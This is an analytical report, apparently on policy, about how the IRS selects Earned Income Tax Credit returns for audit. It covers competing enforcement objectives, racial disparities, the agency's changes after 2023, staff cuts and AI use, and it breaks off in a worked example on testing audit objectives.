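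The greedy method had two years of random audit results to learn from, and it chose from a pool that the IRS had already selected at random, so its success does not show that an agency can manage without random audits. Its predictions were also inaccurate enough that it picked many ordinary returns by accident, which gave its selections some of the variety of a random sample. The researchers warn that this variety might not be enough with a larger population and budget.

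The more profitable methods tended to choose people with higher incomes. The optimistic method chose the most people with incomes above $1 million, where predictions were least certain, but found no more money than the greedy method. More audits help if predictions are uncertain because the model has too few examples, but they may not help if adjustments for such people vary too much to predict well.

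The test also used research audits for every result. If an agency chose taxpayers at random but audited them by mail, many might not reply, and the agency would not know whether their returns were correct. Random selection can correct for bias in which returns an agency examines, but the audits must also be thorough enough to establish what each person owed.

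## The case for each objective, and who should decide

Better records would help an agency pursue any of the four objectives, so it would still have to choose among them. All four have serious defenders, including several inside the IRS. They argue about who should bear the burden of enforcement as well as how much money it brings in.

### Sparing people who filed correctly

IRS officials told GAO that they pursue a low no-change rate to avoid burdening people who obeyed the law. The Internal Revenue Manual, the agency's internal rulebook, also treats this as a measure of fairness. If an agency accepts more fruitless audits to collect more tax, more innocent people lose time to audits and, in pre-refund audits, wait longer for their refunds.

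But the no-change rate ignores the size of errors. In Black and colleagues' simulation with a fixed number of audits, ranking returns by the size of the error put about 223,000 more people a year through audits that found nothing, but uncovered $7.2 billion more in unpaid tax, or about $32,000 for each extra fruitless audit. Some people would refuse that trade, but the no-change rate counts only the fruitless audits and not the tax recovered. The IRS can also lower the official rate through default closures, which doesn't help innocent taxpayers.

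### Stopping credits before the money goes out

When the IRS disallows a credit before paying the refund, it has nothing to collect afterward, whereas a sole trader who hid income already has the money and may never hand it over. IRS officials also told GAO that EITC returns need more audits because so many of the payments are improper. The political argument is that a credit with a reputation for waste is easier to cut. In 1997, tougher enforcement was a condition of preserving the EITC's funding.

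Federal law adds to the pressure to reduce improper payments. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires agencies to assess every program that pays out more than $10 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If a program is at risk of significant improper payments, the agency must publish an estimate of them, a plan to correct them and yearly targets for reducing them. An agency fails to comply if any of its programs has an error rate of 10% or more.

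The EITC is far above that limit. Older estimates put its improper payments near a quarter of spending, and in fiscal year 2025 they were 32.7%. The figures below come from the credit's entry on the federal payment accuracy website, *Internal Revenue Service*, and for 2026 from the Treasury's entry, *Department of the Treasury*.

| Fiscal year | EITC payments | Improper share | Improper amount |
|---|---|---|---|
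| 2021 | $68.3 billion | 27.8% | $19.0 billion |
| 2022 | $57.5 billion | 31.6% | $18.2 billion |
| 2023 | $65.4 billion | 33.5% | $21.9 billion |
| 2024 | $58.4 billion | 27.3% | $16.0 billion |
| 2025 | $64.7 billion | 32.7% | $21.1 billion |
| 2026 | $70.6 billion | 32.2% | $22.7 billion |

The yearly changes mean little, because from 2021 to 2023 the margin of error was about 6 percentage points either way and each estimate described claims from roughly three years earlier. For those three years the IRS reported no underpayments, so a parent who wrongly loses the credit in an audit doesn't seem to count as an error.

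The IRS itself has given the best reply to the case for pursuing credits. In a 2021 study, it estimated that getting overclaims of refundable credits below 10% would take 4.2 million more audits, costing $2.5 billion. That is about 13 times as many audits as its refundable credits division did in fiscal year 2022. If the IRS took the money from other enforcement, it would lose an estimated $6.4 billion in revenue. The audits would also delay refunds for low-income people on a scale that the agency considers unfair. It blames most of the errors on complex credit rules and has asked Congress to change the law.

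The financial part of this reply is weaker than it looks. Cutting the EITC's improper payment rate from 27.8% to 10% in 2021 would have saved about $12 billion, nearly twice the $6.4 billion in revenue lost elsewhere. Unless the $6.4 billion already includes those savings, the government would gain money overall. The burden on claimants is the stronger objection, because many of the savings would come from default closures, and some of the people who defaulted would have qualified for the credit.

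Failing to meet the limit doesn't force the IRS to do those audits either. The Treasury's inspector general found the department out of compliance for fiscal year 2025 because of the EITC and three other credits, but made no recommendations about this.

The law also covers only part of what the government loses. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* notes that official estimates of improper payments leave out most of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS put the gap at roughly $600 billion for 2022. In *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection Calls for Immediate Action*, Bryant and Huang (2023), of the Tax Law Center at New York University, argue that the White House budget office has misread the law. Under the office's reading, the IRS must report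 on credit errors more often and in more detail than on larger sources of unpaid tax.

### Finding the most unpaid tax

The government loses as much when a taxpayer hides a dollar of tax as when it wrongly pays out a dollar of credit. An agency that looks for all underreporting treats the two losses alike. It also finds more underreporting than an agency that focuses on credits, almost 80% more among EITC claimants in Elzayn and colleagues' simulation. Bryant and Huang cite estimates that EITC recipients account for 6% of the tax gap and the top 1% of earners for about 28%. The IRS has argued that it collects more by working on the whole gap than by concentrating on credits.

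Those percentages show where the unpaid tax is, not how much the next audit would find and collect. Audits under this objective also cost more, so an agency that adopted it without a larger budget would have to do far fewer audits. People who noticed could then start claiming children who don't live with them. Supporters of this objective therefore need either a larger budget or an argument for leaving most doubtful credit claims unaudited.

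### Getting the most from a fixed budget

Charles Rettig, then the IRS commissioner, defended EITC audits in a 2019 letter to the Senate as the "most efficient use of available IRS examination resources". Congress cut the agency's enforcement funding by about 23% after inflation between 2010 and 2021, according to Bryant and Huang. An examiner can finish an EITC audit quickly, in five hours according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* and in much less by some other estimates. With a fixed budget, an agency that ignores costs will catch fewer people and collect less.

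Bryant and Huang reply that an audit can cost the agency little because the taxpayer can't understand the letter or find the right documents, so the case ends quickly in the government's favor. An agency that ranks returns by revenue per dollar spent on audits may then select the people least able to defend themselves. Their defaults also go into the records used to train the next model, a cycle Bryant and Huang call a "doom loop". Counting only money that taxpayers actually owed, and including their own costs, would remove much of this problem, but the IRS would have to find out how many people who default were eligible.

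### Standards of fairness that conflict

People who call an audit policy fair or unfair often have different standards in mind.

In 2015, GAO recommended that the IRS define fairness in selecting returns. The IRS responded with a three-part definition: pursuing people who don't meet their obligations, respecting taxpayers' rights, and selecting returns "based on the likelihood of reporting errors across all areas of potential noncompliance". The definition doesn't mention race or other demographic groups, and its reference to all areas of noncompliance is hard to reconcile with a program that looks mainly for wrongly claimed credits. In 2025, IRS management told TIGTA that its goal was to select people solely on their risk of noncompliance. On this view, two people with the same noncompliance should face the same chance of an audit, whoever they are.

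Other people want equal audit rates across groups, or rates that rise with income, which Black and colleagues defend as a form of vertical equity. Others care most about people who filed correctly, and want them to face the same audit risk in every group.

An agency usually can't meet all of these standards at once. Suppose renters make more errors than homeowners, and the agency audits 10% of the people with an error and 1% of the people without one in both groups.

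| | Renters | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claimants with an error | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Audits of people with an error | 300 | 150 |
| Audits of people without one | 70 | 85 |
| Audit rate | 3.7% | 2.35% |
| Share of audits that find nothing | 19% | 36% |

The agency gives renters and homeowners with errors the same chance of an audit, and it does the same for those without errors, but it still audits renters more often overall. If it cut audits of renters with and without errors by the same proportion until it audited renters as often as homeowners, a renter with an error would have a 6.4% chance of an audit, compared with 10% for a homeowner with the same error.

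The no-change rates also differ, and someone could object that audited homeowners are almost twice as likely to be innocent as audited renters. To equalize the rates without changing anything for homeowners or for renters with errors, the agency would have to audit 170 innocent renters instead of 70, which would help nobody.

Innocent taxpayers who face the same risk of audit don't necessarily bear the same burden. A pre-refund audit can delay a refund worth several months of a low-paid parent's earnings, while a wealthy investor may hand the audit letter to an accountant. Someone who wants the innocent to bear equal burdens might therefore accept more fruitless audits of investors than of parents.

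Published audit rates show the same conflict in practice. People with incomes above $1 million face the highest audit rates, yet the IRS audits EITC claimants at 5.5 times the rate of everyone else, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. These rates meet the standard that the rich should face the most audits, but not the stricter standard that the rate should never fall as income rises, because the IRS audits people with incomes up to $25,000 more often than those with incomes between $25,000 and $500,000. A third of EITC payments are improper, so someone who thinks audits should target errors could defend the high EITC rate, but someone who wants workers with similar incomes to face similar scrutiny could not.

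The racial gap among EITC claimants is harder to defend under any of these standards. In Elzayn and colleagues' comparison, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others with similar errors, and Black claimants without errors more often than others without errors. The gap therefore fails both the test of equal risk for equal noncompliance and the test for innocent people. People who want audits to follow errors would object to it too, though a difference in audit rates alone wouldn't trouble them.

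The IRS could fairly answer that it selects people on predicted risk because it doesn't know the true errors in advance. But those predictions depend on what the agency looks for and how complete its records are.

### What Congress decides and what the IRS decides

Congress writes the rules for the credit, including the tests for whether a child qualifies, which cause many of the errors. It also sets the IRS's budget and can attach conditions. After the 1997 study of EITC errors, Congress raised the limit on IRS funding by $716 million over five years and directed the agency to spend the money only on EITC compliance, as the IRS's *Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) Program Effectiveness and Program Management* (2002) reports. Congress also passed the law on improper payments.

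Congress also decides which errors the IRS can correct without an audit. In its fiscal year 2021 budget, the administration asked for authority to correct a return that conflicts with a government database. This would reduce the need for audits, but it could also worsen racial disparities, because the birth records have more gaps for Black claimants and the IRS would take away the credit without first asking for proof. The effect would depend largely on which databases the IRS could use.

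The IRS makes most of the remaining choices. The law sets no quota for ordinary EITC audits and doesn't specify whether a model should look for credits or for all unpaid tax. Staff in the refundable credits division set goals in their planning tool, and managers approve the final plan. The Treasury can also give instructions. In August 2022, the Treasury secretary told the IRS not to use new funding from that year's Inflation Reduction Act to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000. The instruction didn't specify what the IRS should look for on the returns it audited.

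IRS officials told GAO that changing the goals in the planning tool tends to produce similar plans. A plan that only protects revenue, for example, looks much like one designed to finish audits quickly. GAO concluded that the IRS might be able to take racial and other demographic disparities into account without giving up its other goals. But the tool divides up audits within a division that mostly checks credits, so it can't show what would happen if the IRS pursued business income instead.

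There are good reasons to leave the details to the agency. Examiners and analysts know which audits work, and they need to respond quickly when people find new ways to cheat. Legislators can also single out an unpopular group. Money that Congress set aside in 1997 gave the IRS a reason to keep auditing low-income workers while it audited fewer wealthy people.

Still, choosing between finding wrongly claimed credits and finding all unpaid tax means choosing which people to audit, and technical skill doesn't qualify anyone to do that alone. Congress or the Treasury could reasonably set the priority in public and leave the formula to the IRS. At present, staff can make this choice in a planning tool without the public learning that there was one.

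### The legal duty of fair treatment

TIGTA writes that the law requires fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers as a standard, and that racial disparities in selecting EITC returns compromise it. The provision it cites, section 1204(b) of the Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998, is narrower. It requires the IRS to evaluate its employees each year on several standards, including whether they treat taxpayers fairly and equitably. It sets no rules for designing a selection model, and a standard for employees is hard to apply when a computer picks the return and no examiner reviews the choice.

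The racial gap raises a separate legal question about disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral burdens one group more than others. Some civil rights laws prohibit this unless there is a good enough justification. But Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on racial discrimination in public programs, applies to organizations that receive federal money, not to a federal agency's own operations. Under the Constitution, a taxpayer would generally have to show that the IRS intended to discriminate, which would be difficult because the IRS doesn't use race as an input.

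For a few years, the clearest instructions to reduce the gap came from the president. Executive orders in 2021 and 2023 directed agencies to advance racial equity. The second covered discrimination by algorithms, and Bryant and Huang relied on it when they called for changes at the IRS. President Trump revoked both orders in January 2025. That April, he made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority.

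An executive order can't repeal a statute, and the 1998 provision still applies. The Internal Revenue Manual has also prohibited discrimination on the basis of race. But the IRS now seems to have no clear legal duty to narrow an unintended gap in audit rates. It also doesn't need a racial justification to change its objective. It can decide to look for all unpaid tax because doing so finds more money, without using anyone's race to select returns. Officials in the refundable credits division have told GAO that they will not use predictions of race for that purpose.

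### Secrecy and disclosure

Taxpayers can't easily challenge an objective they don't know about. The IRS keeps its formulas secret to prevent evasion, and federal tax law lets it withhold its selection standards if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. For example, if sole traders learned that the model rarely selected businesses with receipts under a certain amount, some would report receipts just below that amount.

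Andrew Leahey, a tax lawyer and Bloomberg Law columnist, argues that the IRS should publish its algorithms anyway, along with audit rates by demographic group. He compares this to open-source software, where outsiders can inspect the code and often find flaws that the developers then fix. He also points to the Dutch child care benefits scandal, in which officials flagged people for having a "non-Western appearance" or for giving money to a mosque. Officials can more easily keep using criteria like these when outsiders can't see them.

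The comparison with software is imperfect because a developer can fix a security flaw for every user, while a tax agency that audits fewer than one return in a hundred will always leave most returns unaudited. Publishing the exact formula would show people how to avoid an audit, and rewriting it after each publication would help only until the next one.

Leahey's proposal to publish audit rates by group is much safer, because knowing a group's audit rate doesn't help anyone disguise a return. Publishing the objective is safer for the same reason. Someone who hides income gains little from learning that the IRS looks for the largest amounts of unpaid tax, but a good deal from learning which entries on a return raise its score. The IRS could therefore publish a model's objective, how often its audits find nothing and whom it selects, while keeping the inputs and their weights secret.

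More openness about the objective would also prevent some confusion. Leahey suggests in a column that Black taxpayers may face more audits because the IRS gives more weight to hidden income than to wrongly claimed credits, but Elzayn and colleagues found the reverse.

Inspectors can examine the secret parts on the public's behalf. GAO, for example, found that the DDb's risk scores were outdated and reported this without revealing the formula. But the IRS had used those scores for more than two decades by then, so such inspections are a poor substitute for publishing the results regularly.

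## What the IRS changed in its EITC audits after 2023

After researchers reported the racial gap in January 2023, the IRS cut the number of EITC returns it audits by more than half in a year. It changed how it selects returns more slowly, and the new method is still designed to find people who don't qualify for the credit.

### Two letters to the Senate

On May 15, 2023, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden, chair of the Finance Committee, about the study. The IRS was checking how much its audit priorities, its automated selection and the data available to it contributed to the gap. Werfel promised changes before the next filing season. He also ruled out using estimates of race to choose whom to audit, though the IRS would use them to study past audits.

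In a second letter, dated September 18, the IRS (2023) said it would do substantially fewer mail audits of four credits in the coming fiscal year: the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit, the American Opportunity Tax Credit and a credit for health insurance premiums. The IRS argued that some people audited over basic errors can lose credits they qualify for, and that the number of EITC audits was a major cause of the overall racial gap.

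The IRS had also adjusted the DDb's scoring and was testing two other ways of selecting EITC returns. It promised to report the results of both tests publicly.

The plan also dealt with tax preparers. IRS research suggested that preparers with questionable practices disproportionately serve low-income people, people of color and people with limited English. If the IRS stops a preparer who adds ineligible children to hundreds of returns, it prevents those errors whatever criteria it uses to select returns for audit.

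### Fewer EITC audits, but as many audits overall

In May 2025, TIGTA reported the results of the first change. Its figures cover the Taxpayer Services Division, which handles most EITC audits, and the staff numbers are planned full-time positions.

| | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITC audits started | 183,607 | 86,521 | −53% |
| Other audits started | 64,526 | 160,107 | +148% |
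| All audits started | 248,133 | 246,628 | −1% |
| Staff for EITC audits | 926 | 380 | −59% |
| Staff for other audits | 261 | 743 | +185% |

The division started almost as many audits as before but replaced more than half of its EITC audits with other audits. Nearly all the audits it planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000, so it was other parts of the IRS that moved examiners to auditing the wealthy.

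TIGTA suggests the cut also made it easier for the IRS to follow the Treasury's 2022 instruction about households with incomes below $400,000. But the division's total barely changed, so the switch can't have spared many of them.

### Percentage points and ratios

Cutting audits can narrow a racial gap in percentage points without changing how much more often the IRS audits one group than the other. Let r_B be the audit rate for Black claimants and r_N the rate for other claimants. If the IRS keeps the same share, k, of each group's audits, then:

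Gap: k·r_B − k·r_N = k(r_B − r_N)

Ratio: k·r_B / k·r_N = r_B / r_N

The gap shrinks by the same proportion as the audits, but the ratio stays the same because k cancels out. The table applies the 53% cut to Elzayn and colleagues' probabilistic estimates for 2014. The results are only an illustration, because audit rates had already fallen by 2023.

| | Black | Other | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
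| EITC claimants, 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% | 1.96 | 2.9 |
| EITC claimants, after the cut | 1.41% | 0.49% | 0.92 | 2.9 |
| All taxpayers, 2014 | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| All taxpayers, after the cut | 0.73% | 0.33% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| All taxpayers, with the cut audits moved to people who don't claim the EITC | 0.88% | 0.48% | 0.41 | 1.9 |

The cut would mean about 1,580 fewer audits for every 100,000 Black claimants, compared with 550 fewer for every 100,000 other claimants. Black claimants, whom the IRS had audited more, would therefore benefit more. But they would still be 2.9 times as likely as other claimants to be audited, because the IRS would be choosing returns in the same way.

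Among all taxpayers, the ratio does fall, because EITC audits make up a smaller share of overall audit risk. It falls further if the IRS moves those audits to people who don't claim the credit. The last row assumes the new audits would be split between Black and other taxpayers in the same proportions as existing audits of non-claimants.

The real cut probably wasn't proportional, because an agency that ranks returns would normally drop the lowest-ranked ones first. That could raise or lower the ratio among claimants, depending on who is near the top of the list. The number of audits alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

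### A new score inside the old system

The IRS introduced a new scoring model for EITC returns in the 2024 filing season. According to TIGTA, it largely replaced the old selection model but still works within the DDb. The new model probably includes the change the IRS described in September 2023 to how it uses information about where children live. The agency's tests suggested that this change would raise the expected return on each audit while narrowing the gap.

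The IRS appears to have started caring more about the size of errors. GAO notes that the agency used audit revenue as a performance measure when it piloted the new scoring model. But most of the errors were still wrongly claimed credits.

The IRS did a preliminary analysis of racial disparities under the new model but told TIGTA it would be premature to report findings until most of the audits had closed. The IRS has to wait for audits to close to learn how much money they bring in or how many end with no change. But it knows whom it has selected as soon as it opens the audits, so it could have estimated audit rates by race much sooner.

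### The two pilots

Both pilots use machine learning, and both test their selections with audits done after the refund.

| | Credit eligibility pilot | Business expenses pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What the model looks for | EITC claims that break the credit's rules | Wrong business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or another refundable credit |
| Planned or actual start | Fiscal year 2025 | August 2024 |
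| First results expected | About a year after the start | June 2025 |

The credit eligibility model is an alternative to the DDb that would replace its rules, its filters and its checks on a child's residency and relationship to the claimant. The IRS expects the model to find all kinds of EITC errors more accurately.

Both systems look for people who don't qualify for refundable credits, so the change is one of method. Better predictions could still narrow the gap, but in Elzayn and colleagues' simulations, more than half of it remained even with perfect predictions of credit overclaims.

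The business expenses model comes closer to changing the objective. It follows up on the finding that looking for all unpaid tax would raise more money and reduce the disparity. The IRS told TIGTA that prioritizing larger businesses may reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those it considers for audit.

But the pilot covers only expenses, and only by mail. Suppose one self-employed cleaner claims $10,000 for supplies that cost $3,000, and another leaves out $40,000 in cash payments. An examiner can catch the first by asking for receipts, but the second, who owes much more, may have receipts for every expense. In the simulations, the largest errors came from hidden business income, so disappointing results from the pilot wouldn't show that the broader objective fails.

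The EITC also complicates audits of expenses, because disallowing an expense raises the person's income, which can raise the credit. For example, if a single parent of three reported a profit of $8,000 for 2014 and an examiner disallowed $4,000 of expenses, the profit would rise to $12,000. The parent would owe about $570 more in self-employment tax but qualify for roughly $1,700 more in EITC, so the government would lose money on the correction. If the reported profit had been $25,000, the same correction would have added the same $570 in tax and reduced the credit by about $800. A model that looks for expense errors needs to predict their effect on the whole return, or it will select people who claimed less than they were due.

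Auditing after the refund spares people in the pilots a delay, but makes the results harder to compare with those of the DDb, whose audits have mostly come before the refund. Someone who already has a $5,000 refund may have less reason to answer the audit letter than someone still waiting for it, and the IRS may struggle to get the money back. A new model could therefore choose better returns to audit than the DDb does, and its audits could still end in more default closures or collect less.

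### No target for the gap

When TIGTA finished its review, the IRS had no results from the new scoring model or the pilots. TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no goals for reducing audit disparities "by race or any other attribute". The IRS judged audit results by the tax assessed, the revenue protected and the no-change rate.

IRS managers replied that they would compare future results with the disparities in published studies and the agency's own research. That gives the IRS a baseline, but it doesn't establish how much improvement would be enough. If the ratio among claimants fell from 2.9 to 2.5, officials could disagree about whether the new model had succeeded.

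The IRS aims to give people with similar noncompliance a similar risk of audit, but TIGTA found it unclear how the agency would measure noncompliance by race among EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues had already measured it by combining ordinary audits with random research audits, so the IRS has a method available. It could aim to keep the difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants with similar errors within a set limit.

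TIGTA recommended that the IRS define measures of success and monitor them. The IRS agreed and said it would check each year which demographic groups it selects for audit, as far as the law allows. It agreed to this after President Trump had revoked the executive orders on racial equity. It did not set a target for the gap between groups.

### GAO's six recommendations

GAO made six related recommendations in 2024, and the IRS agreed to all of them. In July 2026, GAO still listed all six as open, but its latest updates were from January 2025.

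| GAO's recommendation | What the IRS said in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Calculate three no-change rates | It would include them in its June 2025 review of the DDb |
| Write guidance on using research about fairness to plan audits | It expected to finish this in January 2026 |
| Set up a systematic review of the data and assumptions in its selection algorithms | It had a process, which could take three to four years from January 2023 to implement fully |
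| Write guidance on checking the DDb for demographic bias | It was working on this and expected to finish an analysis of selected cases by September 2025 |
| Use other measures besides the no-change rate to judge the DDb | It had also reviewed revenue protected |
| Check the reliability of the birth and custody records | It expected to finish by July 2025 |

The IRS may have acted on a recommendation that is still open. The agency said it had already acted on the third and fifth, and GAO planned to ask for documents before deciding whether those actions were enough.

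The fifth recommendation comes closest to changing the objective, since revenue protected reflects the size of errors. But it shares a weakness with the usual no-change rate. If a mother never receives the audit letter and loses a $5,000 credit she qualified for, the IRS can count $5,000 as protected. Adding this measure could shift audits toward people with large credits who are unlikely to reply. The IRS would have to separate out default closures for this measure too.

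### The staff cuts of 2025

The 2023 plans relied on the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that gave the IRS $79 billion in additional funding. Congress had cut this to $26 billion by March 2026, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot*. The IRS used up the enforcement portion at the end of 2025.

The IRS also lost many of the people who do audits. More than 25,000 employees left between January and May 2025, including more than 4,000 tax examiners and 3,000 revenue agents, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Examiners and Agents Slammed in Staffing Cuts, Watchdog Says* (2025). About a third of the cuts came from the office that deals with small businesses and self-employed people.

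These figures come from TIGTA's August 2026 review of enforcement trends, as reported in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started, individuals above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Audits started, individuals at or below $400,000 | more than 329,000 | 329,000 | 264,000 |
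| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Additional tax proposed after audits | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |

In 2024, the IRS shifted audits toward people with high incomes, as it had said it would. In 2025, it cut audits of people both above and below $400,000, and those above made up about 14% of new individual audits, down from 15% in 2024. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that individual audits fell 30% from 2024 to 2025, although the counts by income add up to a fall of only about 21%.

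Partnerships were another priority in the September 2023 letter, but the IRS started far fewer partnership audits even in 2024, before the staff cuts. TIGTA attributes the decline to a reorganization, staff moves and training delays, and later to the cuts.

The cuts make it harder to look for all unpaid tax. Officials in the division for small businesses and self-employed people told TIGTA that they had paused new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because they didn't know what resources they would have. Examiners in that division have the skills to find hidden business income. The additional tax that examiners proposed after field audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount proposed after mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion. These figures show how much the IRS relies on mail audits, which are cheaper, when it is short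 of staff. They don't show that it returned to auditing low-income claimants, because many mail audits have nothing to do with the EITC.

Large audits can take years, so the full effect on revenue will come later. The number of audit and collection staff fell further, to 17,517, by January 2026. The IRS hired more than 4,000 people during 2026, but its total headcount hardly changed (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). In November, TIGTA said that the headcount was in line with historical levels but that many experienced employees had left (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*).

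### More AI, with fewer people to check it

The head of the IRS wants an "AI-first" agency that gets more work out of its remaining staff. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It kept 65 of them off the public list because they were too sensitive or were research projects.

Even on the internal list, GAO found no information on how more than a quarter of the uses were meant to benefit the agency. For an audit selection model, a statement of the intended benefit would be a natural place to record the objective. The IRS also had no plan for filling gaps in its staff's AI skills.

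The Washington Times (2026) reports that in early 2025 the agency's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. That unit appears to be the one that estimates taxpayers' race from names and addresses, so the loss could make the promised demographic monitoring harder.

Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, describes a September 2026 report in which TIGTA found that the IRS was inconsistent in tracking how it checks the quality of data in high-impact AI models. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, apparently covering the same report, writes that the IRS now has hundreds of AI uses and hasn't yet assessed the risks of some. Data checks matter for audits because a careful check of the DDb's data could have revealed years earlier that fathers' numbers were missing from birth records.

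A February 2026 policy requires the IRS to independently review every high-impact use of AI, but allows it to run a high-impact pilot without one or more of the minimum safeguards. An experimental audit model could therefore affect taxpayers before all the safeguards are in place.

The newest project applies after the IRS has flagged a return. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Taxpayer Services Division is piloting an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of tasks on its own. Jim Clifford, an official in the division, said the agent would read a taxpayer's reply, summarize it, build a case and hand it to an employee to decide. The IRS has no date for introducing the agent but plans to extend it to other areas if the tests succeed.

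The agent could affect who gets audited even though it won't make that choice. If it halved the time examiners spend on a mail audit, those audits would bring in twice as much revenue per dollar of examiner pay. An agency that ranks returns by revenue per dollar would then do even more mail audits relative to in-person audits.

The agent could also affect how audits end. Many claimants lose the credit because the IRS considers their proof insufficient. If the agent recognized that a landlord's letter and a school record together prove where a child lived, fewer eligible people might lose their credits. But if it left the landlord's letter out of its summary, the employee might reject a valid claim without seeing it. The IRS could test this by having examiners read a random sample of replies in full and comparing their decisions with those based on the summaries. The agent would have nothing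 to read when a claimant never replies.

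## How to specify, test and revise an objective

The IRS changed its EITC audits without first deciding how large a racial gap it would accept. An agency can avoid this by choosing its objective in six steps and recording each one in writing so an overseer such as GAO can check the work.

This example uses an invented tax agency. It receives 1 million returns a year that claim a refundable credit, 200,000 of them from Black taxpayers, and it audits 10,000. Its current model looks for wrongly claimed credits. The agency wants to know whether to look for all unpaid tax instead.

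### Step 1: Write down the purpose and what stands for it

The agency first states what its audits are for, in words a legislator would understand. It then defines the quantities that represent that purpose in the model. The most important is the label, the recorded result that the model learns to predict.

| Item | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find as much unpaid tax as possible among people who claim the credit, without taking the credit from people who qualify |
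| Label | Tax correctly owed minus tax reported, as established in a line-by-line audit |
| Threshold | None for ranking returns, but an audit counts as finding an error only above $200 |
| Constraint | 10,000 audits a year, with the current share of business returns |
| Costs | Examiners' pay, overhead and collection |
| What the label leaves out | Tax the agency never collects, income that left no record, taxpayers' time, delayed refunds, and effects on people it doesn't audit |

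The label covers only the first half of the purpose, so the agency has to measure separately whether eligible people lose the credit because they never answered a letter.

An overseer can test the label's definition by asking two analysts to calculate the label for the same 50 finished audits. If their amounts differ, the definition is too vague. Under GAO's 2021 accountability framework for AI, agencies should similarly define performance measures that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible".

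Agencies often record what a system does but not why. The IRS had documents from 2001 on how well the DDb's rules worked, but GAO found no justification in them for creating those rules. Agencies also tend to pick a label because they already have the data, and that choice can change who is selected even if the model predicts the label well.

### A label replaced in health care

The best-known example comes from American hospitals. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for programs offering extra care to people with complex health needs. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted medical costs rather than health needs.

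At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients' medical costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

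The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total medical costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The researchers then worked with the algorithm's maker, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When they and the company replaced the cost label with one that combined predicted health and predicted costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment on existing records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients received care.

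In health care, the poorly chosen label kept Black patients out of a program that could help them. In tax enforcement, looking for wrongly claimed credits puts more Black taxpayers through audits, which most people want to avoid. In both cases, nobody could have found the cause by checking only how accurately the model predicted its label.

### Step 2: Test several objectives on random audits

The tax agency can run the same kind of comparison on its random research audits. It trains a model for each objective, applies the models to returns they weren't trained on, and scales the results up to 10,000 audits a year.

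| Objective | Audits that find an error | Unpaid tax found | Cost | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Black share of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit overclaims | 84% | $50 million | $1 million | 2.15% | 0.71% | 43% |
| All unpaid tax | 78% | $90 million | $4 million | 0.75% | 1.06% | 15% |
| All unpaid tax, same share of business returns | 80% | $58 million | $1 million | 1.75% | 0.81% | 35% |

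All of these figures belong in one table because each column alone would lead officials to a different choice. Officials who saw only the share of audits that find an error would keep the current objective. If they saw only the unpaid tax, they would choose the second objective and then discover that they couldn't afford it. With $1 million to spend, the agency decides to test the third.

The overseer should ask for every objective the agency tried, including any it dropped before writing the table. The overseer should also check that the returns came from random audits, since records of ordinary audits can't show what the current model misses.

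### How many selections are enough

The agency has 20,000 random audits, and its models select the top 1%. Each row of the table therefore rests on only 200 returns. To find out whether the difference between 43% and 35% could be due to chance, the agency calculates its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one sample to another:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

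Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of returns selected. With 200 returns from each model:

√(0.43 × 0.57/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

The 95% margin of error is about twice that.

| Selections from each model | Standard error | Plausible range for the 8-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.9 points | −1.5 to 17.5 points |
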